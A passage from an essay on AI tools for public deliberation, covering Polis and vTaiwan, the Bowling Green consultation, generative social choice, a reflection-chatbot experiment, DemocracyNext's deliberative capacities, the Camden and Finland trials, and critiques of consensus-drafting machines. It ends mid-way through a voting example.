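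The map helped this discussion of values by showing that people on both sides of the safety dispute valued safety but disagreed about the facts. That was useful even if nobody revised their values, because an argument about accident rates is easier to settle than one about whether safety matters.

vTaiwan's effect on government is harder to judge. g0v's page counts 26 cases by February 2018 and says that 80% of them led to "decisive government action", which implies that about five did not. This is the organisers' own count, and action need not mean a law. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, credit vTaiwan with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation, the same number that g0v gives for cases discussed.

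Some cases moved quickly. Slides on Speaker Deck show that vTaiwan began discussing a new legal form for closely held companies on 1 February and that a draft act went to the legislature on 1 May. But a consultation can also leave the law unchanged. Small and colleagues list online alcohol sales among the issues that Polis addressed in Taiwan, yet the Taipei Times reported in August 2022 that the law still banned them and that an amendment to allow them was only then going to a public hearing. Delay may have been the right choice, because groups working on addiction and drunk driving strongly opposed the change.

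The Living Library's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* calls vTaiwan a disappointment and compares it with Decide Madrid, a city platform where residents submitted 28,000 proposals, one of which became policy. Volunteers now run vTaiwan without direct government support, according to the non-profit People Powered (quoted on Scrapbox, 2025).

### Language models and Bowling Green

Organisers of a conversation with thousands of statements have a lot to read. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), some of Polis's makers considered using language models to help, but found that limits on how much text a model could take in at once reduced the quality of the results. Slides by Simon Wright on newer versions of Polis describe reports that a model writes as votes come in, advice to moderators on which statements to admit, and help for participants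 in wording their own.

The largest American test took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, the organisers asked people in the surrounding county what they wanted the area to be like in 2050. Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered* counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 responses, and Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* counts 3,940 ideas. Jigsaw, the Google unit that helped run the exercise, used its Gemini-based tool Sensemaker to group the ideas by theme, measure how much agreement each attracted and write a public report. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* says this took minutes instead of the days or weeks needed by hand, although such summaries can contain errors.

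Turnout was high for a local consultation. PBS puts it at about 10% of Bowling Green's residents, though people elsewhere in the county could also take part. Doug Gorman, the county's senior elected official, told PBS that an ordinary town hall draws 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. But participants were still self-selected, as at a town hall. They voted on an average of 131 ideas each, about 3% of those submitted, so the average participant saw only a small part of the discussion.

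According to Warren County government's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), the county brought local leaders together after the exercise to develop projects, based partly on Sensemaker's report of 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Most of the findings that Polygraph highlights concern things residents want, such as arts venues, better roads and bicycle paths. These findings are useful for planning, but they are opinions about policy and don't show whether anyone's values changed.

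A national follow-up used the same platform. According to PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*, the pollster Scott Rasmussen recruited about 2,500 Americans at random from every congressional district and made the sample representative by age, race, party and education. This sampling addresses the self-selection in Bowling Green but gives up mass participation, as Fishkin's trilemma predicts.

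Governments elsewhere have continued to adopt these tools. Gelauff lists a national system in Finland, which moved to new software in 2026, and a version for the UK's Department for Education. The largest conversation in Gelauff's data is still from 2018, when 33,547 people told the German left-wing movement Aufstehen what it should stand for.

### Representing people who disagree

A consensus list omits whatever people disagree about. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish and colleagues (2023) use a language model to produce a slate of statements that represents a divided population proportionally. For example, if the slate has five statements for 100 people, each statement should represent 20 of them. People first give their opinions in their own words. The model then predicts how much a person would like a given statement and writes new statements to suit particular groups.

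The method guarantees a property called balanced justified representation. The algorithm assigns each person to one statement on the slate, in groups of equal size. Suppose that 20 people, a group large enough to deserve its own statement, would all rate a missing statement, such as "Prison is justified only if it prevents crime", at 4 out of 5 or higher. Then at least one of them must have an assigned statement that they also rate at 4 or higher. Fish and colleagues prove that for some populations no slate can satisfy a stronger guarantee, that no such group unanimously prefers another statement to the ones its members have.

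In outline, the algorithm works like this:

1. Ask the model for the statement that makes its 20 keenest supporters as satisfied as possible, judging by the least satisfied of the 20.
2. Add the statement to the slate, assign those 20 people to it and remove them.
3. Repeat with the people who remain until there are five statements.

The proof starts with any 20 people who would all give some missing statement at least a 4. Just before the algorithm removes the first of them, all 20 are still present, so it could choose their statement and satisfy 20 people at that level. The statement it actually chooses does at least as well, so the person it removes must rate that statement 4 or higher.

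This assumes that the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), extends the guarantee to models that make errors. If the model's predictions are wrong by at most $\beta$ and its drafts fall short of the best by at most $\delta$, the guarantee holds with a slack of $2\beta + \delta$. Other drafting errors limit the guarantee to larger groups. With errors of half a point each in prediction and drafting, the slack would be 1.5 points, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

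Fish and colleagues tried the method in a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Of 100 participants, 93 felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the slate of five statements. High ratings, like endorsements of group statements, are weak evidence by themselves, and comparing methods is more informative. Gelauff describes a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which people in a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm than by one from Polis.

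### How the software shapes the map

Polis's makers want to move power over the agenda from organisers to participants. Gelauff's analysis suggests that much of that power stays with the software and the convener.

The software always looks for at least two groups, so a public that agreed about nearly everything would still appear on the map as two camps. Three quarters of the conversations for which Gelauff had a figure ended with exactly two groups. The grouping also depends on the order in which votes arrive, because each calculation starts from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it matched the published number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. Neither count is clearly more correct.

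This bears on the fourth test of genuine revision, that an equally fair tool should not have led to a different result. A small, defensible change to the same tool produced a different number of groups in more than a third of conversations. The group boundaries also affect the consensus score. In the example above, if the software had drawn the groups so that X's 70 supporters split 42 and 28, with Y's support still even, X would have scored 0.48 and beaten Y.

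Polis also decides which statements people see. The chance that a statement comes up next is proportional to

$$\left[a\,(1-p)\,(1+E)\,\left(1 + 8\cdot 2^{-S/5}\right)\right]^2$$

where $a$ and $p$ are the estimated shares of voters who agree and pass, $E$ measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map, and $S$ is the number of votes so far. The last factor gives new statements a chance. The first favours statements that people already like: after ten votes, one that everybody accepted is 121 times as likely to come up as one that everybody rejected, if they separate people equally. (A bug switched off this weighting between March 2025 and July 2026, and Gelauff suggests using that period to measure its effect.)

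Statements in Polis usually draw more agreement than disagreement. This was true of 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author. Organisers who announce that a divided public has surprising common ground should compare their result with that figure.

Conveners also influence the conversations. They write a median of 23 opening statements, and in about half of the conversations new statements stay hidden until a moderator approves them. Across all the conversations that Gelauff could classify, moderators rejected about 45% of participants' statements, though the share in a typical conversation was much lower. Many rejections may be reasonable, since moderators in the Uber consultation removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. But Polis does not tell participants what happened to their statements, so it fails the test that people should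 be able to trace and contest how a process represents them.

### Whether a map changes anyone's mind

Even a perfect map might only record the views that people already hold. If Ruth, from the earlier example, thinks that criminals should suffer in proportion to their crimes, she can vote on 50 statements about prison in a few minutes, appear in the right place on the map, and leave with her values unchanged.

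Small and colleagues reply that people respond to what the map shows them. They hypothesized that displaying common ground in real time, alongside people's own opinion groups, would help move deadlocked issues forward. Ruth might have assumed that people who want fewer prisoners don't care about victims. If the map shows that most of them want victims to have a say in release decisions, she learns that she was wrong about her opponents. Her own view of punishment could stay the same, but she may now be willing to listen to their arguments.

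The map could also give Ruth a reason to doubt her own view. If people who disagree about most things all reject a principle she holds, they are less likely than a group of allies to be making the same mistake. Someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should give that some weight. But Ruth might change her view only because she doesn't want to be the odd one out, and then the map would have influenced her through social pressure rather than reasons.

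The most relevant evidence comes from Yang and Bachmann's account of a vTaiwan workshop on AI regulation in December 2024. After 104 people had voted on Polis, 44 came to a meeting in Taipei, where a moderator presented the group-informed consensus. The attendees then rated the five statements that had most divided the online voters, discussed them, and rated them again. 53% changed their rating on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and 30% changed theirs on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. Support for government action to stop AI reinforcing stereotypes rose from −0.17 to 0.69 on a scale from −2 to 2.

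So people did change their answers, but the workshop cannot show that the map was the cause. They had also spent the meeting in discussion, there was no comparison group without a map, and the participants were self-selected. Some would probably have given a slightly different answer on a five-point scale the second time anyway. Yang and Bachmann also warn that displaying votes live can push people towards the prevailing opinion. The discussion also concentrated on divisive statements, whereas the reply depends on the effect of unexpected agreement.

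In the Habermas Machine experiments, people in the control groups who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. This is some evidence against the reply, but it is only suggestive because those people did not see a map of where they agreed.

Many participants may never see the finished map. Only about 8.5% of those in Gelauff's data came back for a second session, although Polis tracks people by browser cookies and probably misses some who return. Conveners can show the map during voting, but early visitors see it before most of the votes are in. For the map to prompt second thoughts across a whole public, someone has to bring the results back to the people who voted, as the Taipei workshop did for a few of them.

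Small and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that no study had yet measured how Polis's display affects behaviour. Polis already has separate settings for no display, a simple list of majority opinions, and the full map. A convener could randomly assign participants in one conversation to these settings and ask about their values before the conversation, straight after it and some months later.

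## The case for AI that supports reflection and leaves the talking to people

An opinion map can show Ruth where she stands on prisons without prompting her to ask why she thinks criminals should suffer. Supporters of reflection tools want AI to raise that question and then leave her to talk it over with other people. They think participants should reach and word their own conclusions, partly because people who do so can later defend those conclusions or see when to give them up.

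The political theorist Robert Goodin calls the private part of this work "deliberation within". A person weighs the considerations and imagines other people's perspectives before any discussion begins. Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied citizens' juries, which resemble small citizens' assemblies, and found that participants' attitudes shifted more while they gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussions. But people who reflect alone have nobody to contradict them, and the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that they tend to collect reasons for what they already believe, because reasoning evolved for arguing with others. A chatbot might challenge them somewhat by asking questions, without giving them the answer.

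### An experiment with a questioning chatbot

In October 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT published a test of this idea, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, with 1,173 US participants in 391 groups of three. It had four steps:

1. Participants read a neutral briefing on one policy and rated their agreement with it from 1 to 7. The policy was a work requirement for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.
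2. For seven minutes they talked to a chatbot, wrote down their thoughts alone, or watched an irrelevant video. The researchers assigned them at random.
3. They rated the policy again, then discussed it by text for ten minutes with two people from the same condition. No AI took part.
4. They rated the policy a third time.

The writers and the chatbot users worked from the same three questions: what they thought and why, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how an opponent might argue. The chatbot ran on Gemma, an open Google model, and replied in two or three sentences. It was instructed not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the user's view, or imply that changing one's mind is a sign of better thinking. It could ask how the policy would work step by step, and it could introduce one competing consideration.

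One participant supported the Medicaid work requirement because they thought people who want help from the government should contribute to society. The chatbot asked how this would work in practice, and the participant admitted to having only an abstract argument. When the participant later said that health produces wealth, the chatbot asked how that fitted with the principle of contributing. The participant saw that the requirement was circular, because people need health to work but would have to work to get health care. In the group discussion, the participant still defended the principle but said that the policy might hurt people too ill to work. Their agreement fell from 5 to 4.

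### Measuring the quality of a discussion

The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 as a way of measuring political deliberation. The adapted version gives each relevant message points for seven things:

- whether it responds to what others have said (0 or 1)
- how fully it justifies its demand, from no reason at all (0) to two complete arguments (3)
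- whether it appeals to the common good
- respect for the groups that the policy affects (0 to 2)
- respect for other people's proposals (0 to 2)
- respect for counterarguments, from ignoring them (0) to valuing them (3)
- whether it looks for a compromise (0 to 2)

A message that says only "I'm against it" scores very low. A participant who acknowledged the advantages of facial recognition, explained why live scanning covers too many people, and proposed searches with a warrant after a crime would score well on several measures. A group's score is the average over its messages.

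The researchers report differences between conditions as Cohen's $d$, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores, $s$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.23 points higher than groups that had watched the video ($d = 0.31$) and 0.19 points higher than groups that had written alone ($d = 0.27$). Both results remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, while writing alone did not detectably improve on the video. If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen video group about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. A group would gain 0.23 points if roughly one message in four earned an extra point, for example by making a complete argument instead of half of one.

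It is less clear what improved. The researchers ran 21 tests, comparing the three conditions with each other on each of the seven dimensions. Only one was significant at the usual 5% level (chatbot users justified their claims more fully than writers), and chance alone would produce about one. The gain was larger in the 303 groups that began with people on both sides ($d = 0.38$). The researchers found no gain in the 88 one-sided groups, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of the same size.

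The scores came from Gemma, the model behind the chatbot, so it might have favoured a style of argument that it had encouraged people to use. Its scoring instructions did not include the group's condition, and its group scores correlated at 0.88 with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, though that is also a Google model. Human raters, a more independent check, scored a sample of 108 messages. Their total scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70, but were within one point of Gemma's for only 48% of the messages that both judged relevant. Random scoring errors would usually hide an effect, so Gemma's possible bias towards the style the chatbot encouraged is the bigger worry.

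### Whether participants changed their views

The study did measure changes of view, but only on the policy and only within a session of about half an hour:

| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating during the seven minutes | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between for, neutral and against | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change over the whole session, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

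More than a sixth of the people who watched an irrelevant video gave a different answer afterwards, so some of the change in every column is noise. The chatbot users moved more than the others before the discussion, and the video watchers partly caught up during it. By the end, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount. The chatbot seems to have made opinions change sooner without increasing the total change.

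Before the discussion, chatbot users also rated their understanding of their opponents' reasons higher than video watchers did ($d = 0.16$), but the difference was no longer significant afterward. People who wrote alone ended the seven minutes with slightly more extreme views than video watchers, as Mercier and Sperber would predict. But 41.7% of them admitted to gaps in their knowledge, compared with 21.5% of chatbot users, probably because the written instructions always asked about gaps and the chatbot only sometimes did. A fixed list of questions may work better than a chatbot for making people notice what they don't know.

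None of this is evidence that people revised their values. The Medicaid participant still believed that people should contribute, but changed their mind about one way of applying that principle. Asking how a policy works in practice will often have that result, because it tests the link between a value and a policy, not the value itself.

### Whether questions can steer

A chatbot can influence people without stating an opinion, because every question directs attention to some considerations and away from others. Suppose one chatbot asks Ruth whether longer sentences reduce crime, and another asks her what a murderer deserves. Neither chatbot says how many people should be in prison. But the first frames punishment as a way to prevent crime, and the second as a way to give people what they deserve, so Ruth might revise her values after one conversation but not the other.

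The chatbot in the experiment could also introduce arguments. It told one opponent of facial recognition that a supporter might value identifying suspects quickly. That participant later told the group that the technology could help catch criminals and find missing people, but remained as opposed to it as before. The researchers present this as a more balanced justification, under a title that begins "Steering Identical Initial Concerns". The chatbot also had instructions to summarise the user's view towards the end of each conversation, so even this tool did a little drafting.

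DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, a July 2026 paper on technology for deliberation, quotes Shutaro Aoyama, who helped develop a Japanese reflection tool called Cartographer. He warns of "ventriloquism with good UX", in which the software produces a coherent view on someone's behalf and returns it as if they had expressed it themselves.

The experiment is somewhat reassuring because it showed no sign that the chatbot pushed everyone towards one answer. Over the whole session, participants moved against facial recognition and the Medicaid requirement by about a third of a point on each issue, and their views on broadcasting hardly changed. The direction did not differ between conditions. The chatbot also did not noticeably pull people towards the middle. After the seven minutes, chatbot users' views were 0.06 points more extreme than video watchers'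 on a scale from 0 to 3 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.19).

The researchers conclude that the chatbot does not systematically steer people, though they acknowledge that even a carefully neutral chatbot could. Their main evidence, that total movement was similar in all conditions, is weak because total movement ignores direction. The comparison of direction over the whole session also includes ten minutes of human discussion, which could have weakened the effect of any earlier push from the chatbot. Most chatbot users rated it as neutral, but they would also have done so if it had steered them without their noticing.

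The design does not test the objection about Ruth. Since the chatbot users and the writers had the same three questions, comparing them shows the effect of a conversation, not of the questions. Researchers could test the objection directly by applying the fourth test of genuine revision to a questioner. They would randomly assign people to two neutral chatbots, one that asks mainly about consequences and another that asks mainly about rights or desert, and see whether the two groups reach different views.

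Human facilitators also choose questions, and they seldom work from a script that outsiders can read. The researchers published the chatbot's full instructions, so critics can check them for slant and rerun the experiment with other questions.

### Practice in deliberating

DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, gives another reason for people to do the deliberating themselves. It argues that assemblies, besides producing recommendations, exercise seven "deliberative muscles", capacities that grow with practice and weaken without it. Williams's advice to develop general capacities for finding moral mistakes also supports this, since a society that revises its values once will have to do it again.

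| Capacity | AI use that may strengthen it | AI use that may weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Asking people to state their values and notice tensions | Inferring their position from demographic data |
| Reasoning | Turning dense briefings into audio or video | Weighing the competing arguments for them |
| Dialogue | Live translation and captions | Drafting a participant's contribution |
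| Vulnerability (sharing feelings, tolerating conflict) | Pointing out an objection that the group has passed over | Softening harsh words, or simulating the people affected |
| Collaboration | First summaries for the group to correct | Handing back a finished account of what the group said |
| Imagination | Finding precedents from other places and times | Asking a model what the future could look like |
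| Facilitation | Private hints to a novice facilitator | A moderator that rations speaking time |

The paper sorts the uses by a distinction from the complexity scientist David Krakauer. A tool complements a skill if people keep the skill when the tool is gone, as people trained on an abacus can still do arithmetic without one. It competes with the skill if people get worse at the skill without the tool.

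There is moderately good evidence that assemblies build these capacities. Studies that DemocracyNext cites found that participants were afterwards more tolerant of other people's political views, trusted fellow citizens more and talked about politics more with family and colleagues. But tolerance and trust are attitudes, and someone can have both without being good at weighing evidence.

There is much less evidence on how AI affects the capacities. The paper cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading comprehension lowered people's performance once the help stopped, but those were individual tasks with right answers. For deliberation, it relies mainly on practitioners, one of whom described an "instant lacklustreness" when AI takes over making sense of a discussion. DemocracyNext acknowledges that many of the tools have not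 been put through Krakauer's test, so its classification rests largely on deduction. One of the paper's four authors co-founded Dembrane, a company whose tools appear among the good examples.

The October experiment comes close to Krakauer's test, because the chatbot improved a discussion it took no part in. But participants discussed the same policy they had just prepared for, so they may have had better arguments about Medicaid without being better at arguing in general. Researchers could find out by inviting the same people back a month later to discuss a different policy without the chatbot.

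### AI at each stage of an assembly

Reflection is only one part of a citizens' assembly, and organisers could give AI at least eleven other jobs. One is translation, which is useful at every stage. AI translation lets people speak in their own language and costs less than interpreters, but models handle widely written languages best, so speakers of other languages would get a worse service.

During planning, AI could group public suggestions, as Sensemaker did in Bowling Green, so that residents help set the agenda. But respondents would again be self-selected, and they tend to be richer and better educated than average.

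In the learning stage, AI could simplify and summarise briefings, suggest questions for experts, and answer questions when no expert is available. Summaries help people who struggle with long documents, but can contain errors or omit one side. Suggested questions might give people the confidence to challenge an expert, but might also replace the questions they would have thought of themselves. Answering questions is the riskiest of the three, since participants may have no easy way to tell if an answer is wrong or one-sided.

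Five more uses belong to the deliberation itself:

- Stanford's automated moderator ran 2,069 small groups in one process that would otherwise have needed more than 500 human moderators. But software may miss body language, distress and inequalities within a group.
- Live scoring of the discussion could alert a facilitator to a neglected objection. If participants knew about the scores, they might start talking for the sake of them.
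- A devil's advocate can test an agreement that came too easily, but may push its own line. Open-ended questions reduce that risk.
- Combining the notes of many groups lets more people take part. Participants can watch a person sort notes on a whiteboard, but they can't watch a model do it.
- Drafting consensus statements, as the Habermas Machine does, saves time but gives the model some of the influence of a participant.

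At the follow-up stage, AI could explain the recommendations to different audiences. This would help the recommendations reach more people, but if AI wrote separate versions for people of different political leanings, it could end up telling each group what it wants to hear.

DemocracyNext would allow some of these more readily than others. It treats translation and transcription as nearly harmless to people's skills. Having AI write a first summary takes away some practice, but that may be worth it if participants then correct the text. DemocracyNext objects most to AI that takes over facilitation or making sense of a discussion, because those activities are part of deliberating. It leaves open one hard case, in which a tool produces a better recommendation and participants understand why it is better but could not have produced it themselves.

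### Trials in Camden and Finland

Camden Council (2025), a London local authority, promised that a conversation about adult social care would use "the power of AI" to give thousands of residents a say. It was the first trial of Waves, a method from the think tank Demos that alternates between a large public and a small panel. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes four phases, all online:

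1. Over 1,200 residents said what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care.
2. Organisers invited a representative panel of 50, chosen by lot from those residents. The 41 who attended heard from experts, ranked ten priorities and suggested actions.
3. More than 550 residents commented on the results so far.
4. Thirty panel members returned and agreed on what they expected of individuals, communities, care workers, the council and national government.

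The delivery budget was £31,500, not counting staff, reporting or evaluation. About half of the residents in the first phase had never taken part in a council consultation, although 67% were women.

AI did less than the launch suggested. The platform for the first phase predicted how residents would vote on one another's answers to identify likely consensus, but Camden did not use those predictions because it had technical questions that the provider had not resolved. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) warns readers to treat the panel's ranking of actions as an early step, partly because of limitations in the software that produced it.

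Software let the panel hold some small-group discussions without a facilitator by nudging people who had not spoken. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, one of the organisers reports that some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. That improvement is a small sign of the growth in skill that DemocracyNext hopes for. Across the sessions, 83% to 93% of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their views, but quieter people still said little, and several participants found even 10 to 15 minutes too long. Demos is undecided about doing without human facilitators.

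Between 83% and 97% of the panel backed each of the final expectations, well above the 73% threshold it had set for consensus. Some expectations, such as acting "Respectfully & With Kindness", would be hard to vote against. But one panel member's remark that they had a wish list and now had to struggle with how to fulfil it suggests real thought. Only 41 of the 1,200 residents, about 3%, had the briefings and discussions. Waves connects mass participation to deliberation, but most participants still don't deliberate, so Fishkin's trilemma remains.

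In winter 2025, organisers of a Finnish citizens' assembly on energy consumption tested several ways of using generative AI to help participants write a statement. In *Supporting Citizens’ Assemblies with AI Tools*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues explain that producing such statements is often laborious, and that AI could help to form questions for experts and to summarise, prioritise and edit arguments. They evaluate the pilot through observation and through surveys of participants and facilitators, to work out which jobs to leave to people. Prioritising calls for the most caution, because a model that ranks arguments has begun to weigh them on the participants' behalf.

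## The case that drafting consensus is not deliberation

Some critics accept the Habermas Machine's results but deny that the people in its experiments deliberated. The dispute is partly about what "deliberation" means, but it matters for value revision because revised values should be based on reasons. The critics think that people have too little chance to hear and test reasons when a machine writes their conclusion for them.

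### Nobody answers anybody

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, accepts in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that the findings are statistically sound. But he argues that deliberation is a social process in which people respond to one another. He asks readers to imagine people in isolated pods who develop policy by interacting only with the machine, and so never respond to each other.

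Suppose two members of a group disagree about punishment. Ruth writes that murderers deserve to suffer, while Omar thinks suffering is never good in itself. If Omar finds a trace of Ruth's view in the first group statement, he can criticise it, but his critique goes to the machine and Ruth sees only a revised statement. She doesn't learn that anyone objected to her principle, and she never has to defend it. In a conversation, Omar could ask her whether a murderer who has completely changed after 40 years should still suffer, and she would have to respond.

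Sætra thinks this kind of friction matters most for democracy, because disagreement and emotion help people understand the values behind an opinion. He also points out that the researchers measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect their opponents. A group might have found wording everyone could accept without addressing the underlying tension. In *AI and Deliberation. Moving from Sophisticated Polling to the Order of Discourse*, Reber similarly complains that new tools of this kind resemble sophisticated surveys more than genuine deliberation.

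Tessler and colleagues concede that a policy may be harder to carry out if the participants who agreed on it do not trust each other, but reply that privacy reduces social pressure. In surveys after the sessions, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. Tessler and colleagues add that a face-to-face meeting builds trust only among those present, while its decisions may affect far more people.

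These replies justify privacy, but participants can answer each other without giving it up. A mediator could pass Omar's objection to Ruth without his name and ask her to respond before it drafts anything. So the claim that drafting consensus is not deliberation counts more against the version the researchers tested than against drafting in general.

The objection is also weaker when applied to value revision than to deliberation, because people sometimes change their values after reading a book, though the author never answers them. But a book gives a whole argument from someone who believes it, whereas Ruth receives a text the machine chose because she and her group will probably like it.

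### What Habermas meant by agreement

Palomo Hernández argues that the developers misunderstood the role of agreement in Habermas's theory when they named their machine after him. Habermas distinguishes communicative action, in which people are open to reaching an understanding, from strategic action, in which they only try to get their way. People who offer reasons sincerely have to presuppose that agreement is possible, or there would be little point in offering them, but their discussion has not failed if they still disagree at the end. In a 2022 article, Habermas calls consensus "unattainable".

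On this view, a decision is legitimate because of the procedure that led to it. People may presume that a good procedure gives a rational result, but they may reopen the result, and the rules of the discussion, at any time. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also starts from Habermas. He accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but thinks a consensus generator raises problems about the nature of the agreement it produces.

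One such problem follows from Habermas's account of moral validity, which *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises as the claim that valid norms are those to which everyone affected could agree in rational discourse. Agreement is then evidence that a norm is valid. If people have heard every objection to a norm and still accept it, the norm has probably withstood them. But agreement is weaker evidence if someone has searched for whatever text people will accept.

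A simple model shows why. Suppose that a draft's appeal to a group is $e = m + w$, where $m$ measures how well its reasons would survive scrutiny and $w$ measures how agreeable its wording is. If the two vary independently between drafts and follow bell curves, and the machine picks the draft with the highest $e$, the expected share of the winner's lead that comes from better reasons is

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

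where $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_w$ are the standard deviations of $m$ and $w$. If drafts vary twice as much in wording as in reasons, only a fifth of the lead comes from reasons, and generating more drafts doesn't change that share. The Habermas Machine's drafts all respond to the same few opinions, so they may well differ more in wording than in the quality of their reasons, though nobody has measured this.

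Tessler and colleagues can reply that a statement of common ground may record what the group still disputes. They also hope for "meta-consensus", in which people who disagree with an outcome accept it because the process was fair. This is a good defence of their aim, but the machine they tested still chose drafts by predicted preference. A statement that set out a disagreement would have won only if the group was predicted to prefer it to one that didn't.

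Palomo Hernández overstates his case in two places. He claims the machine has failed if it doesn't produce an agreement, but a ranked vote nearly always has a winner, even if everybody dislikes all four candidates, so a group that agrees on nothing would still receive a group statement. That is arguably worse, because only the endorsement ratings would reveal the problem. He also claims that, by design, the final statement is closed to further debate, but the developers describe their statements as proposals within a larger process. For example, a human facilitator might edit one before sharing it, or a public exercise might help set the agenda for a citizens' assembly.

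### One idea of democracy among several

Palomo Hernández argues more broadly that the developers built one contested idea of deliberation into the machine and treated it as neutral. They judge a process by its efficiency, fairness and scalability, and he thinks each of these involves a political choice.

His criticism of the system's fairness concerns the 2022 version, which chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. He calls this rule utilitarian because it treats satisfying people's preferences as the goal, whereas deliberation is supposed to give people room to ask what their preferences should be. The 2024 version replaced the average with a simulated election. He also objects that scalability here means adding more individuals, and leaves out the collective bodies that carry arguments between a small meeting and the wider public. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms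 Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) extends this criticism to the European Union's use of technology in its citizens' panels.

Palomo Hernández's point about the agenda matters most for value revision. He argues that a model trained on past politics will reproduce past ideas of what is political, and will not identify a settled consensus as something to reopen. A language model generated the experiments' questions from examples the developers had written, which ranged from whether horoscopes are good for people to whether to "further increase" corporate taxes. The developers wanted potentially divisive questions, and removed those likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments.

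This would be a serious defect in a tool for finding moral mistakes, because some of the wrongs that worry Williams will be practices that hardly anyone disputes. Most Romans would not have called slavery a divisive question. A tool that looks for common ground on known controversies would miss these cases, however good its drafts were.

The defect is easy to fix, though, because the machine doesn't generate the questions. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that participants could choose their own topics, and says that many of his criticisms apply to other organised forms of deliberation. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) makes a similar point about citizens' assemblies, whose sponsors select the experts and set the pace, and which have so far struggled to redefine the questions they receive. Every format involves some idea of democracy. That doesn't excuse the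 developers, but it means a critic has to show that their idea is worse than the alternatives, or harder for participants to notice and change.

### Conflict and its losers

Agonists, such as the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, think that no procedure can remove conflict from politics. Mouffe thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who keep fighting for their positions but accept one another's right to do so. She argues that every consensus excludes somebody. On this view, presenting a text as everyone's position makes it harder to see who was excluded and harder for those people to organise.

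Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, for example, to keep the southern states in the Union. Some of its supporters disliked slavery but preferred the amendment to secession. It was an attempt at common ground, but the enslaved people who would have suffered for it had no part in the discussion. A mediator working from congressmen's opinions might have drafted something similar that they strongly endorsed. Abolitionists who rejected such compromises kept the morality of slavery under debate.

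The statement on speed limits is a similar but smaller case. It left out one participant's call for lower limits, and anyone who read only the statement would not know that a participant's view had been dropped.

Open conflict also leaves some views unheard, because some people stay silent when an argument becomes heated. Writing privately lets them contribute, and the critique round gave minority opinions more weight in the text than their numbers alone would have. The agonist objection is also less opposed to Habermas than it seems. Palomo Hernández follows the political theorist Patchen Markell, who argues that an orientation towards agreement requires people to be free to contest whatever they have agreed.

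The best design reply comes from Zaghouani, who would require each draft to include a "tension" line that names unresolved conflicts of value. The system would then choose the statement $s$ with the highest value of

$$\alpha\,\text{Endorse}(s) + \beta\,\text{Coverage}(s) + \gamma\,\text{Diversity}(s) - \delta\,\text{Erasure}(s)$$

Coverage measures how well the statement reflects every cluster of opinion, diversity measures how well it reflects minority clusters, and erasure measures how far it omits important critiques. If the weights on these measures, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$, are all zero, the system optimises for endorsement alone. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, and people would keep a veto. To test whether Ruth's contribution had shaped a clause, the system would rewrite the clause without her contribution and compare the two versions.

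This is a proposed design, and its last three scores look fragile because they depend on how similar two texts' vectors are. Sentences that take opposite sides on a topic often have similar vectors, so a statement could score well for covering a view it rejects. An agonist would add that mentioning a conflict in one line doesn't let people argue it out. But a reader of Zaghouani's statement would at least know that the conflict existed.

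### How tools construct a collective will

The criticisms so far concern how a mediator treats people's views. Revel and Pénigaud question what the mediator's output could represent even if it treated everyone perfectly. They argue that a public has no single collective will for a mediator to discover, because the result always depends partly on the method used to reach it.

The clearest reason comes from voting theory. Suppose that seven people rank three statements:

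| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

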